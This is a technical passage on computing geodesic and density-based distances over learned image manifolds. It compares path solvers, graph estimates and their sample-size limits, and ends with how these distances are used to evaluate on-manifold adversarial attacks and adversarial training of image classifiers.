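where h is the second derivative of g along z′. One evaluation takes about d + 2 Jacobian products for d latent numbers, of which d are for forming JᵀJ. The generator must be twice differentiable. We know where the path starts and ends but not its initial velocity, which makes this a boundary-value problem.

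The shooting method starts with a guess for the initial velocity, follows the geodesic equation forward and corrects the guess according to where the path ends. In the half-plane test, the correct direction is 45 degrees above the horizontal. With a guess of 50 degrees and the correct speed, the path ends at (1.18, 1.20), 0.27 from the target. On longer paths the same error in direction causes a larger miss, so the corrections may not converge.

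Other solvers adjust the whole path at once. Many use Newton's method, which needs derivatives of the geodesic equation and therefore second derivatives of the metric. Estimating these numerically in a 32-dimensional latent space takes roughly 2,000 Jacobian products per node. *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (Arvanitidis, Hauberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that these derivatives are often so ill-conditioned on learned manifolds that Newton's method fails. On three difficult synthetic datasets, Matlab's standard solver bvp5c failed on almost half the pairs of points.

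Their own method represents the path by its accelerations at a few nodes, 10 by default. It computes the positions and velocities that those accelerations imply, uses the geodesic equation to get new accelerations from them, and repeats until the old and new accelerations agree. If the full update makes the disagreement worse, the program tries a third of it, then a ninth and a twenty-seventh. The method solved almost all the problems on the three datasets. It still needs the first derivatives of the metric. Cunningham (2026), in *Learning Normal Coordinates on Riemannian Manifolds with Flow Charts*, warns that these can be unreliable when a learned metric changes rapidly.

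*Bayesian Quadrature on Riemannian Data Manifolds* (2021) combines the two approaches. The fixed-point method finds a path, which becomes the starting point for a more precise boundary-value solver. If the fixed-point method fails, the program skips that pair, because the solver is very unlikely to succeed.

The Fermat distance has a much cheaper equation. Sorrenson and colleagues write it for a path φ with constant L2 speed as

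φ″ = β (s·φ′) φ′ − β ‖φ′‖² s

where s is the score. Each node needs one evaluation of the score and no Jacobian products. Constant L2 speed also makes the calculation more stable. Under constant metric speed with β = 1, a thousandfold drop in density would put the nodes a thousand times closer together.

### Starting from a graph

All these methods improve a single starting path, so the result may depend on that path. A graph search compares many routes. The program scatters nodes over the latent space or uses the training images as nodes, joins each node to its neighbours, and computes the length of every edge under the metric. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest route along the edges. It can also find the distances from one image to every node in a single run, and *Geometry-Aware Hamiltonian Variational Auto-Encoder* uses it to draw distance maps of a latent space.

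Most of the computation happens before the first search. With 10,000 nodes and 100,000 edges, checking nine interior points on each edge takes about 900,000 runs of the generator, though later searches can reuse the results. *Atlas Generative Models and Geodesic Interpolation* (2021) describes a version that organises the latent codes in a k-d tree, a data structure for finding neighbours quickly. Searching a graph requires only edge lengths, so the metric doesn't have to be differentiable.

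Graph routes zigzag, so they overestimate distance. If every edge points 30 degrees away from the true direction, the route is 15 per cent too long, however short the edges are. Sorrenson and colleagues found that routes become rougher as the dimension rises, so they use the graph route as a starting path and smooth it by relaxation, which moves the nodes until the geodesic equation holds. The graph is meant to provide the right general route, and the smoothing removes most of the excess length. If the graph has no nodes near the shortest route, smoothing may still converge to a longer one.

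The table compares the methods for a generator with d latent numbers and a path of N segments.

| Method | Work per iteration | Needs from the metric | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on nodes | about N Jacobian products | first derivatives of the generator | slow convergence, wrong route |
| GEORCE | about Nd products and N matrix inversions | G and its first derivatives | wrong route, high cost for large d |
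| Fixed-point geodesic solver | about N(d + 2) products | G and its first derivatives | no convergence, wrong route |
| Graph search | none after measuring the edges | lengths only | zigzag routes |

### Networks that predict the path

Evaluators who need thousands of distances can train a network to predict the paths. Tauberschmidt and colleagues use a path of the form

(1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ + t(1 − t) φ(x₀, x₁, t)

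where the network φ supplies a correction to the straight line. The factor t(1 − t) is zero at both ends, so the path always reaches the two images.

Cunningham instead trains a network to produce normal coordinates, in which the geodesics from a chosen point become straight lines. Across sixteen test geometries, the trained network was typically 60 times as fast as the fixed-point solver and 72 times as fast as GEORCE at comparable error. These figures exclude training time, so the approach saves time only over many measurements. GEORCE also gave more accurate results when run in the network's coordinates, so an evaluator can use the prediction as a starting point. The network can underestimate the distance, so measuring the length of the predicted path under G is safer.

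### How numerical errors show

A solver can converge to a path that is shorter than all nearby paths but longer than a path elsewhere. Arvanitidis and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on points from half a sphere and ran three solvers on the same pair of latent codes. The fixed-point method gave a length of 2.52, bvp5c gave 3.65 and an older solver gave 3.30. An evaluator who used only bvp5c would have overestimated the distance by at least 45 per cent.

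Rygaard and Hauberg give an example with a surface shaped like an egg tray. BFGS and Adam never left the initial curve, because the surface is symmetric about the straight line between the endpoints and the gradient along that line doesn't push the path to either side. GEORCE found a much shorter route around the bumps. It is also guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, and Rygaard and Hauberg advise running it from several initial curves and keeping the shortest result. The initial curves should include randomly bent ones and, where possible, a graph route. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out that solvers and metrics are separate choices, so running two solvers under one metric is another way to check the result.

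Using too few segments can make the computed length too small. In the earlier generator, the standard deviations rise and fall across a gap, which gives the crossing a length of 50.4. If one segment spans the whole gap, the standard deviations are the same at both ends, so the sum of differences gives a length of zero and the solver will choose that route.

To detect this, the evaluator should double N, run the solver again and compare the lengths. In a benchmark on the hyperbolic plane, GEORCE gave a length of 1.2434 with 50 segments and 1.2498 with 100, a rise of 0.5 per cent. On a 50-dimensional sphere, the same change raised the length from 0.53 to 0.97. The lower value could come from a shorter route or from a sum that missed part of the length. Remeasuring the 50-segment path with many extra points on each segment would show which explanation is correct.

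*Short and Straight* (2023) also checks whether γ′ᵀGγ′ stays constant along the path, as it must for any solution of the geodesic equation. In a comparison on an MNIST autoencoder, the paper's numerical solver passed this check, while straight latent lines and a learned curve did not. However, a path can pass without being a geodesic. The straight line in the half-plane test has a constant speed of 2, but the equation requires y″ = −4 and the line has y″ = 0. Even a path that satisfies the equation everywhere may not be the shortest.

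When two routes are nearly equal in length, a tiny change in an endpoint can switch the solver from one to the other. On a circle of radius 1, the routes to a point 179 degrees away have lengths 3.12 and 3.16, so the switch barely changes the distance. The error is larger if the solver sometimes misses a much shorter route. The triangle inequality exposes this error, because the distances from x to two points a and b can't differ by more than the distance between a and b. If a and b are 0.01 apart and the solver reports 2.5 for one and 3.3 for the other, the larger value is too high, provided the solver calculated the lengths of both paths accurately.

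### Why the result is an upper bound

The geodesic distance is the smallest length of any path between the two images, so the length of any such path is an upper bound on it. The path must reach both images, so a shooting path that misses its target doesn't give a bound. The evaluator must also measure the path's length accurately, preferably with many more points than the solver used. The reported value may then be larger than the perturbation's true size under the chosen metric, but not smaller.

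A reported length within the attacker's budget proves that the perturbation is allowed, but a length over the budget doesn't prove that it is forbidden, because a shorter path may still exist. Poor solvers therefore make errors look further away and classifiers look more robust, so evaluators should use the same solver and settings for every classifier they compare.

Under the inherited metric or a generator's pixel pullback, the chord (the straight-line pixel distance between the two images) is a lower bound on the geodesic distance, so it limits how much a computed path can overstate that distance. If the chord is 2.00 and the best path found has length 2.06, further searching can reduce the result by at most 3 per cent. It therefore makes sense to measure the straight line in latent space first, especially since Shao and colleagues found such lines close to geodesics in their models. A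 wide gap can remain even when the solver has found the shortest path, because the shortest path across a curved surface can be much longer than the chord.

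## How finite samples limit the estimate

For natural images, an evaluator has to estimate the metric from a finite set of samples. A shortest-path solver uses that estimate as if it were exact, so a better solver cannot correct errors in it. The simplest approach joins nearby images into a neighbourhood graph and adds up the L2 distances along the shortest route, which requires no generator or density model.

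### Measuring along a graph of samples

Isomap, a manifold-learning method from 2000, made this approach well known. It draws an edge from each sample either to every other sample within an L2 distance r or to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. The graph distance between two samples is the length of the shortest path along these edges.

The estimate works well for small families of images. An early test used 698 rendered images of a face that varied in two pose angles and one lighting angle. The three coordinates that Isomap recovered correlated with the true angles at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92. A grid of that many images would have about nine values for each angle.

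Graph distance contains two errors that work in opposite directions. Every edge is a chord, so the route cuts corners and comes out too short. The samples also rarely lie exactly on the shortest path, so the route zigzags and comes out too long. Increasing r makes the corner-cutting worse and the zigzags milder. Bernstein and colleagues bounded both errors in a theorem that *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* restates as

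(1 − C h/r) d_G ≤ d_M ≤ (1 + C r²) d_G

Here d_G is the graph distance and d_M the geodesic distance. The sample spacing h is the largest distance from any point of the manifold to its nearest sample, and C depends on the manifold. The theorem requires h/r to be small enough. The original version also required that no shortest path bend around a hole or an edge of the manifold, but later work replaced this requirement with a limit on how sharply shortest paths curve.

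A more explicit version limits r by the surface's curvature. r must be at most (2/π) r₀ √(24λ) to keep the error from corner-cutting below a fraction λ, where r₀ is the radius of the tightest bend. It must also be smaller than the gap between separate stretches of the surface. On a circle of radius 1, r can be at most 0.31 for an error of 1 per cent.

The matching condition on sampling density requires about 100,000 random samples on this circle to guarantee both errors below 1 per cent with 95 per cent probability. About 160 are enough in practice, because a route round a circle can't zigzag and the samples only need to leave no gap wider than r. The theorem establishes that graph distances converge, but its condition can greatly overestimate how many samples an evaluator needs.

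### Shortcuts

Suppose the manifold is a 350-degree arc of a circle of radius 1. Its two ends are 0.174 apart in a straight line and 6.109 apart along the arc. We place n samples evenly along it, including one at each end, and choose r.

The radius must be large enough to join neighbouring samples but too small to join the two ends of the arc. With 36 samples, neighbours are 10 degrees apart, as are the two ends, so any radius that connects the arc also joins its ends. The graph distance between the ends is then 0.174, although the arc is 6.109 long. With 37 samples, neighbours are 0.169 apart, and any radius between 0.169 and 0.174 gives a graph distance of 6.101, which is 35 times as large.

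Joining each sample to its two nearest neighbours can also create the shortcut. With 37 evenly spaced samples, the second-nearest neighbour of one end is the other end, and this rule needs at least 72 samples to avoid joining them. Random samples leave uneven gaps, so it takes about 300 of them to have a 95 per cent chance that some radius connects the arc without joining its ends.

A path that a solver finds on a known surface gives an upper bound on the geodesic distance. A graph distance does not, because the graph's edges leave the surface and can take shortcuts. A shortcut makes a perturbation look smaller than it is, and the classifier then looks less robust than it is. This error can't be detected from the result alone, because 0.174 is a plausible distance between two neighbouring images.

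### Why dimension matters so much

Halving the sample spacing on a surface of intrinsic dimension d requires about 2^d times as many samples. This is 4 times as many for d = 2, 8,192 times for d = 13 and 67 million times for d = 26.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call a set of samples a δ-cover if every point of the manifold lies within δ of a sample. They build covers of flat surfaces from regular grids. With the number of points along each side rounded up, their grids use 450 samples to cover two squares of side 20 at δ = 1, 1,682 at δ = 0.5 and 6,498 at δ = 0.25. The grid for a single 13-dimensional cube of side 20 uses more than 10²⁰ samples at δ = 1.

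These counts depend on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of pixels. One such square needs only 225 balls of radius 1, but covering everything within distance 1 of it takes at least 49,900 if the ambient space has 784 dimensions, by another of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bounds. A graph for a metric that lets paths leave the manifold therefore needs far more nodes than a graph for paths that stay on it.

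Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of image datasets precisely. Haldar and colleagues collected estimates for MNIST that range from 13 to 38. Halving the spacing between samples takes 8,192 times as many images if the dimension is 13, and about 275 billion times as many if it is 38. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, equivalent to a grid with about two values in each direction for 13 dimensions, or 1.3 for 38.

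The methods give different results partly because they measure the data at different scales. A strip of paper 1 metre long and 1 centimetre wide looks one-dimensional from a distance and two-dimensional up close. Similarly, noisy images vary in every pixel direction at distances smaller than the noise.

Diffusion models can also be used to estimate the dimension, but with the same difficulty. Bamberger and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kharitenko and colleagues that the Jacobian of a denoiser, a function that predicts the clean image from a noised one, converges to the projection onto the tangent space. The trace of that projection, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the intrinsic dimension. If images with 784 pixel values spread along a flat 13-dimensional surface with standard deviation 1, and noise already in the images has standard deviation 0.01, the trace of an ideal denoiser's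 Jacobian depends on how much noise the model adds.

| Standard deviation of added noise | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 13 |

At the lowest noise level, each of the 771 normal directions contributes 0.1 to the trace, but together they contribute 77. Counting only the large eigenvalues would give 13 at all three levels. On real images there may be no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, so the count depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses.

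### The best possible rate

The bound on the graph's error has one term proportional to h/r and another proportional to r². Their sum is smallest when r is proportional to the cube root of h, which gives a relative error of order h^(2/3). If the manifold can be flattened without stretching into a convex region, a sharper bound gives an error of order h.

Much better estimates are possible in principle. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* proves that an estimator can achieve a relative error of order h² by reconstructing the surface from small flat pieces and measuring shortest paths on the reconstruction. It also proves that no method can improve on this order for surfaces with two bounded derivatives. The reconstruction used in the proof is not computationally feasible. The tangential Delaunay complex is more practical but requires the tangent space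 at every sample, which it may be possible to estimate from the same data.

The table gives the factor by which the number of samples has to grow, ignoring logarithmic terms.

| Intrinsic dimension | To halve the spacing | To halve the graph's error bound | To halve the best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 740,000 | 91 |
| 26 | 67 million | 550 billion | 8,192 |

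Aamari and colleagues extend the theory to smoother surfaces. They assume that n samples lie exactly on a connected manifold, with a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere on it. If the manifold has k bounded derivatives, some estimator of it has an expected error of at most

C (log n / n)^(k/d)

where the error is the largest distance from a point of either surface, true or estimated, to the other. Apart from the logarithm, this is the minimax rate, the best rate that any method can guarantee for every manifold and distribution that satisfies the assumptions. Aamari and colleagues show that estimating geodesic distance is no harder than estimating the manifold itself, and prove a matching lower bound. For k = 2, this agrees with the h² rate, because the spacing of random samples is of order (log n / n)^(1/d).

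Smoothness can compensate for dimension. With dimension d = 26, halving the error takes 8,192 times as many samples when the smoothness k is 2, but only 91 times as many when k is 4. Image manifolds are probably not this smooth, because sharp edges make even the one-parameter family of images of a moving disc non-differentiable unless we blur the images.

The reach τ is harder to estimate than the geodesic distance. With an estimate of τ, an evaluator could apply the arc-chord bound to the L2 distance instead of finding a path. But when a sharp bend determines the reach, the best possible error in estimating it falls only as n^(−(k−2)/d). For k = 3 and d = 13, halving that error takes 8,192 times as many samples, compared with 20 times for the geodesic distance. For k = 2 the exponent is zero, so more data do not guarantee a better estimate.

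High dimension also weakens the check of discarding half the samples to see whether the distances change. Discarding half widens the spacing between samples by only 5 per cent when d = 13 and 3 per cent when d = 26, so the distances will barely change even if they are far from correct. Doubling the spacing when d = 13 would mean keeping one sample in 8,192, or seven of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

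### Perturbations smaller than the gaps between images

Adversarial perturbations are usually much smaller than the distances between training images. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on a sphere in 500 dimensions that were on average 0.18 from the starting points. It would take more than 10³⁷⁰ random samples to expect one that close to a given point.

Noise alone can keep photographs farther apart than the length of an adversarial perturbation, however many photographs are collected. Two 224 by 224 pixel photographs of the same scene, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 per channel value, are about 5.5 apart in L2 distance. Zhao and colleagues fooled ImageNet classifiers with perturbations whose L2 norm averaged 0.47.

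To measure such a perturbation with a neighbourhood graph, an evaluator adds the original image x and the perturbed image x′ as nodes. The radius r must exceed the gaps between samples, or the graph splits into disconnected pieces. The perturbation is shorter than r, so the graph joins x directly to x′. By the triangle inequality, no route through other samples is shorter than this edge. The graph distance therefore equals the L2 norm of the perturbation, wherever the other samples lie.

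Forbidding the direct edge makes the result worse. If the nearest other photograph is 5.5 from both x and x′, the route through it has length 11, even though the perturbation has a norm of 0.47. The length of 11 reflects the gap between photographs and gives almost no information about the perturbation.

For on-manifold perturbations, the L2 norm may be the right measure. When the reach is much larger than the perturbation, the geodesic and chord distances are nearly equal, so the graph is correct but unnecessary. If the manifold bends at a scale smaller than the gaps between samples, the graph distance is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the samples. For example, a wavy curve with a wavelength of 0.2 and an amplitude of 0.05 is 46 per cent longer than the straight distance, but samples one wavelength apart all lie on a straight line.

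A graph is more useful for perturbations larger than the spacing between samples, such as a change from one style of handwriting to another. It can measure these to a resolution of about r, set by the edges along the route, but only if the data are dense enough to prevent shortcuts off the manifold.

### Noise, separate pieces and changing dimension

The minimax rates assume samples without noise. Suppose instead that each of D pixel values contains independent noise with standard deviation s. If two clean images are a distance c apart, the noisy versions are about

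√(c² + 2s²D)

apart. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and s = 0.01, the term 2s²D is 30.1. Take a straight path of length 20 and divide it into four edges. Each edge has a true length of 5 and a measured length of 7.4, for a total of 29.7. With 20 edges, each has a true length of 1 and a measured length of 5.6, so the total is 112. Adding samples and shortening the edges therefore makes the estimate worse.

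If the noise level is known and the same everywhere, the evaluator can subtract 2s²D from each squared distance. In this example, the corrected squared distance would still vary by about 0.11, which is acceptable for an edge of length 1 but large for a perturbation of 0.47, whose square is 0.22. The L2 distance from x to x′ needs no correction, because both contain the same camera noise. If the noise level is unknown or varies, the evaluator has to denoise the images first, which requires a model of the manifold.

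A graph can represent a manifold with separate pieces by assigning an infinite distance to samples that no path connects. But the number of pieces depends on r, the radius within which samples are connected. If two classes are 0.3 apart, they are separate at r = 0.2 and connected at r = 0.4. There may be no radius that keeps each class in one piece without joining the two classes.

Unusual images may also drop out of the graph, because they lie in regions where samples are sparse. In two dimensions, a region with a hundredth of the usual density has ten times the usual spacing, but in 13 dimensions the spacing is only 1.4 times as wide. Isomap users can delete the few samples that have infinite distances to most others. In a robustness test, deleting them could remove the images on which the classifier is most fragile.

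The data may also lie on several manifolds of different dimensions. When Isomap was applied to 1,000 handwritten 2s, thin tendrils stuck out from the main mass of data, each formed by digits with a progressively more exaggerated extra stroke. A single estimate of the intrinsic dimension can't describe both a tendril and the main mass. If a dataset is a union of manifolds, the minimax rate depends on the dimension of each, so a sample large enough for one manifold can be too small for another.

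Bamberger and colleagues' convergence theorem for their learned metric requires only that the data form a manifold in a small region around the point of interest, and the dimension may differ from point to point. The theorem therefore covers separate manifolds, but not the points where manifolds of different dimension meet.

Near such meeting points, geodesic and L2 distance can also differ substantially even when two points are close together. Aamari and colleagues analyse two straight lines that meet at an angle, a shape whose reach is zero. If the angle is 90 degrees, the geodesic distance between two points on different lines, equally far from the corner, is 41 per cent longer than the L2 distance, however close they are to the corner. A neighbourhood graph that joins these points directly underestimates the geodesic distance, although the error is small relative to the length of a long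 route that passes the corner once.

### Estimating Fermat distances

Density-based distances need an estimate of the density as well as a path. The traditional estimate comes from the spacing of the samples. Where neighbouring samples are a distance c apart, the density is roughly proportional to 1/c^d. A step of length c has a Fermat length of c/p^β, so the graph gives the edge a length proportional to

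c^(βd + 1)

In two dimensions with β = 1, this is the cube of the L2 distance.

The method provably converges, and Sorrenson and colleagues give the rate as exp(−θ₀ n^(1/(3d+2))), where n is the number of samples, d is the dimension and θ₀ is an unknown positive constant. Doubling n^(1/(3d+2)) takes 256 times as many samples in two dimensions and 2.2 trillion times as many in 13.

Earlier papers had not compared these estimates with true distances, so Sorrenson and colleagues tested them on five two-dimensional datasets with known densities: a normal distribution, a mixture of three normal distributions, a noisy circle, a noisy spiral and two interleaved spirals. For 1,000 random paths per dataset, they measured each path's length under the true density and took the logarithm of its ratio to the true distance. A logarithm of 0 means the path is a shortest path, and 0.1 means it is 10.5 per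 cent too long.

The traditional graph improved extremely slowly with more samples, even for the normal distribution. Four other ways of calculating edge lengths from nearest-neighbour densities did about as badly on the mixture of normal distributions. When the same calculations used the true density, the paths converged quickly, so the main source of error in two dimensions was the density estimate, not the graph.

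Sorrenson and colleagues replaced that estimate with a normalizing flow, a network that transforms data into simple noise. Because its steps are reversible, it can calculate a density at any point. Graphs weighted by the flow's density converged almost as fast as those weighted by the true density.

The advantage disappeared in higher dimensions. In tests with 200,000 samples from normal distributions with up to 25 dimensions, the paths from all the graph methods rapidly became worse as the dimension rose. That many samples are equivalent to a grid with 447 values in each direction in two dimensions, but only 1.6 in 25 dimensions. Few samples then lie near the true geodesic, so even a graph with accurate edge lengths contains no good path.

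Smoothing the graph route with a learned score (the gradient of the log density) kept the error low up to 25 dimensions. The score came from a separate network trained by score matching, because the gradient of the flow's log density was too noisy. Sorrenson and colleagues suspect a general trade-off between estimating the log density accurately and estimating the score accurately. They illustrate it with 1,000 samples from a one-dimensional normal distribution, estimating the density by placing a smooth bump on each sample. The best bump width for the log density was narrower than the best width for the score.

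These results are encouraging, but the 25-dimensional test is easy. The score of a standard normal distribution at x is −x, which a network can learn from far fewer samples than it would need for a complicated score. The distribution also has a single peak and no separate routes, so the solver can't return the wrong one.

The test measures the shape of the path, not the length an evaluator would report. Sorrenson and colleagues calculated every length with the true density, which is unknown for photographs. If a flow overestimated the log density by the same amount everywhere, the shortest path would not change and the flow would score 0 on this test, but every distance calculated from it would be too short.

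### What a learned model adds

A generator, flow or score network gives a value at every point, including points between training images. It can therefore assign different lengths to two perturbations that are both much smaller than the gaps in the data, which a graph with L2 edges cannot do. It is also faster on new images because it doesn't search for neighbours. Bamberger and colleagues report that their network is up to 400 times as fast as nearest-neighbour methods.

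The finer resolution comes from how the network fills gaps, not from additional data. Bamberger and colleagues' training objective shows this, because with finite data its exact minimiser is a classical estimate, a weighted average over the training images. Suppose two training images are 1 apart, and we evaluate this average between them, 0.1 from the nearer one. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the farther image has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times the weight of the nearer one. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the nearer image. Its only large eigenvalue belongs to the direction towards that image, so it contains no useful information about the other tangent directions.

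A trained network can do better because it does not reproduce this minimum exactly. It gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it combines information from training images that the exact average would treat separately. If the real manifold is as smooth as the network's approximation of it, the estimated distance can be much more accurate than one from a graph. If the manifold has bends or gaps that the network smooths over, the distance will be wrong but look just as precise.

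The network's architecture can also cause error. To save memory, Bamberger and colleagues limit the rank of the matrix that their network predicts, and they prove that a rank of 2d − 1 is always enough for a manifold of dimension d. For MNIST, this rank is 25 if d is 13, and 75 if d is 38. If an evaluator chose 25 and the true dimension were 38, the network would have to treat at least 13 tangent directions as normal ones. With a penalty that makes normal steps 100 times as long, the estimated distance for a small change of handwriting in one of those directions would be as large as for a serious departure from the manifold.

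Training several models on different halves of the data shows how much the distances depend on the particular samples, but it does not reveal a bias that all the models share. To detect such a bias, an evaluator can generate images from a known transformation manifold, train the same architecture on them and compare the model's distances with the true ones. The test should match the real dataset approximately in number of samples and intrinsic dimension, because a model that succeeds with 60,000 images of a three-parameter family may still fail with 60,000 images that vary in 30 directions.

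## Finding the smallest perturbation along the manifold and checking its label

With a manifold model, a metric and a path solver, an evaluator can measure the distance between any two images on the manifold. To test a classifier, the evaluator must also find the image on the manifold that is nearest to the original and that the classifier gets wrong. Someone then has to check that this image still belongs to the same class as the original, because a path along the manifold can leave that class.

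### A gradient step of fixed length

Let b be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the latent code z of a generator g. A small step v raises the loss by about bᵀv and has length √(vᵀGv) under the metric G. We want the step of length s that raises the loss most. Setting the derivative of bᵀv − λvᵀGv to zero gives b = 2λGv, so v is a multiple of G⁻¹b. Scaling it to length s gives

v = s G⁻¹b / √(bᵀG⁻¹b)

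and the loss rises by about s√(bᵀG⁻¹b).

In this example, a generator has two latent numbers, and the first changes the image ten times as much per unit as the second, so G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The vector b is (10, 3). The table compares three steps of length 1 under G.

| Direction of the step | Step | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Latent gradient b | (0.100, 0.030) | 1.09 |
| Signs of the gradient | (0.100, 0.100) | 1.29 |
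| G⁻¹b | (0.032, 0.949) | 3.16 |

The loss rises faster per unit of the first latent number, but only because each unit changes the image more. For the same change to the image, the second number raises the loss three times as much. The direction G⁻¹b also leads to the same image however we relabel the latent codes, which is not true of the other two directions.

Under the pixel pullback, ManiFool follows this direction for rotations and shifts. The direction becomes unreliable where G is nearly singular. If a diagonal entry of G is 0.0001, a step of length 0.1 can move the corresponding latent number by 10, far beyond the region where the linear approximation holds. Adding a small multiple of the identity to G before inverting it limits such steps.

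A good classifier can also make the search harder. Stutz and colleagues point out that if the loss is constant on the manifold near an image, its pixel gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. The latent gradient b is then zero and gives the search no direction. In practice b is small but not zero, and scaling the step to a fixed length amplifies any noise in it, so it helps to start the search from several random points near the original.

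After many steps, the total length walked may exceed the geodesic distance from the original, since the walk can bend. To enforce a budget ε exactly, the evaluator has to compute the shortest path from the original to the current point and, if it is longer than ε, move back along it to length ε. At GEORCE's 68 seconds for a pair of MNIST digits, doing this at each of 40 steps would take 45 minutes per image. Stopping when the total length walked reaches ε is faster and guarantees that the point is within the budget, but it leaves part of the geodesic ball unexplored.

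To find the smallest perturbation instead, the evaluator continues along the manifold until the label changes, computes the shortest path to that point and runs the classifier on points along the path. If the classifier errs earlier on the path, the search can continue from that error. The shortest path to the nearest error normally meets the decision boundary at right angles under G, because a path that meets a smooth boundary at any other angle can be shortened by sliding its endpoint along the boundary. Checking the angle can rule out a candidate, but it can't prove that no nearer error exists, so the reported size remains an upper estimate.

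### Attacks that limit latent coordinates

Most published on-manifold attacks do not measure length along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues looked for a change ζ to the latent code that maximises the classifier's loss on g(z + ζ), changing each latent number by at most η = 0.3. For EMNIST characters, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CelebA faces, they trained a separate generator for each class and kept each of its ten latent numbers between −2 and 2. For FONTS, they could also use the program that draws the letters.

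How far such an attack can move the image depends on the generator. Suppose a latent step of length 1 changes the image by an L2 distance of between 1 and 10, depending on the step's direction. Changing one latent number by 0.3 could then move the image by only 0.3. Changing all ten by 0.3 is a latent step of length 0.95, which could move the image by up to 9.5. The same latent budget therefore allows perturbations whose pixel lengths differ by a factor of more than 30.

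The experimenters used these attacks to test whether robustness on the manifold is the same as generalisation, a classifier's accuracy on new images. They trained five networks for each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked 2,500 test images. They measured the success rate, the share of correctly classified images for which the attack found an error. On FONTS and EMNIST, the on-manifold success rate closely tracked the test error, and both fell as the training set grew. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly depended on the test error, except for networks trained on such attacks.

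On-manifold adversarial training uses the same search to choose training images:

minimise over the classifier f: Σₙ max { loss( f(g(zₙ + ζ)), yₙ ) : every |ζᵢ| ≤ η }

Here zₙ is the latent code of training image n and yₙ is its label. On FONTS this substantially lowered the test error, most of all with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the generator with known transformations (shifts, shears, scaling and rotation) restored the benefit on both datasets and worked better than random transformations, so a poor manifold model seems to have caused the loss.

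On-manifold robustness and generalization are different quantities. Test error averages over random images, whereas an on-manifold attack looks for the worst image near each one. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, for example, a search found errors that random testing had missed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", and their plots do support a close link between the two when only the amount of training data changes.

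### Training against pixel and latent attacks

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues extended these experiments to photographs. They trained the image generator StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes. They then replaced each training photograph, and each of 7,200 test photographs, with the closest image the generator could produce. Every image in the new dataset lies exactly on the generator's manifold, which only approximates the manifold of real photographs.

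One attack on the ResNet-50 networks changed each pixel value by up to 4/255, and a separate attack changed each number in the latent code by up to 0.02. Dual manifold adversarial training uses both attacks and adds the two losses. The table shows each network's accuracy on test images.

| Attacks used in training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
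| Pixel | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both, five steps each | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. Training against both kept nearly all the robustness to pixel attacks and much of the robustness to latent ones. It also helped against attacks not used in training. Compared with training against pixel attacks alone, it raised accuracy from 19.8 to 31.8 per cent under artificial fog and from 42.0 to 51.4 per cent under an L2 attack.

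The table also shows that changing the training method can move generalisation and on-manifold robustness in opposite directions. The network trained with one-step latent attacks was the most accurate on unaltered images, but the one trained with five-step attacks was more robust to the latent attack. Training on pixel attacks slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images but raised accuracy under latent attack from 0.3 to 7.2 per cent.

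*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found a sharper trade-off on CIFAR-10. Training on latent attacks raised accuracy under those attacks from 3.4 to 26.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.8 to 78.9 per cent. On-manifold training therefore raises ordinary accuracy in some experiments and lowers it in others, though the experiments used different generators and perturbation budgets.

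### Comparing attacks that use different units

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 3.4 per cent under the latent attack and 5.4 per cent under the pixel attack. On an ordinary MNIST network the pixel attack was stronger, with accuracy at 3.9 per cent compared with 10.7 per cent under the latent attack. These comparisons depend on the attack budgets, and doubling either budget could change which attack looks stronger. On CIFAR-10 the pixel budget was 8/255 and the latent budget was 0.1. They chose the latent budgets by the quality of the generated images. Measuring both perturbations by L2 length in pixel space, with the latent attack's length taken along the manifold, would give them a common unit.

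Their other experiment does use one unit. It approximates the manifold near each image by a flat space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix for the image's class, which are the directions in which the training images vary most. Because this space is flat, limiting the L2 norm also limits the geodesic distance. With 500 directions, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 12 per cent accurate under attacks in the leading directions and 22 per cent under attacks of the same L2 size in the trailing ones. For an adversarially trained network and 1,000 directions, the accuracies were 59 and 66 per cent, but the paper is inconsistent about which attack produced which.

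This is evidence that networks are vulnerable in directions in which images vary a lot. It is weaker evidence about the data manifold, because there are 500 directions, while most estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are in the tens. A flat space with that many dimensions must contain many images that are not natural.

To explain why adversarial training leaves these weaknesses, Xiao and colleagues studied data drawn from mixtures of normal distributions, for which the manifold is known. They solved the on-manifold training problem exactly and found that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. In this model, on-manifold examples also greatly increase the classifier's loss.

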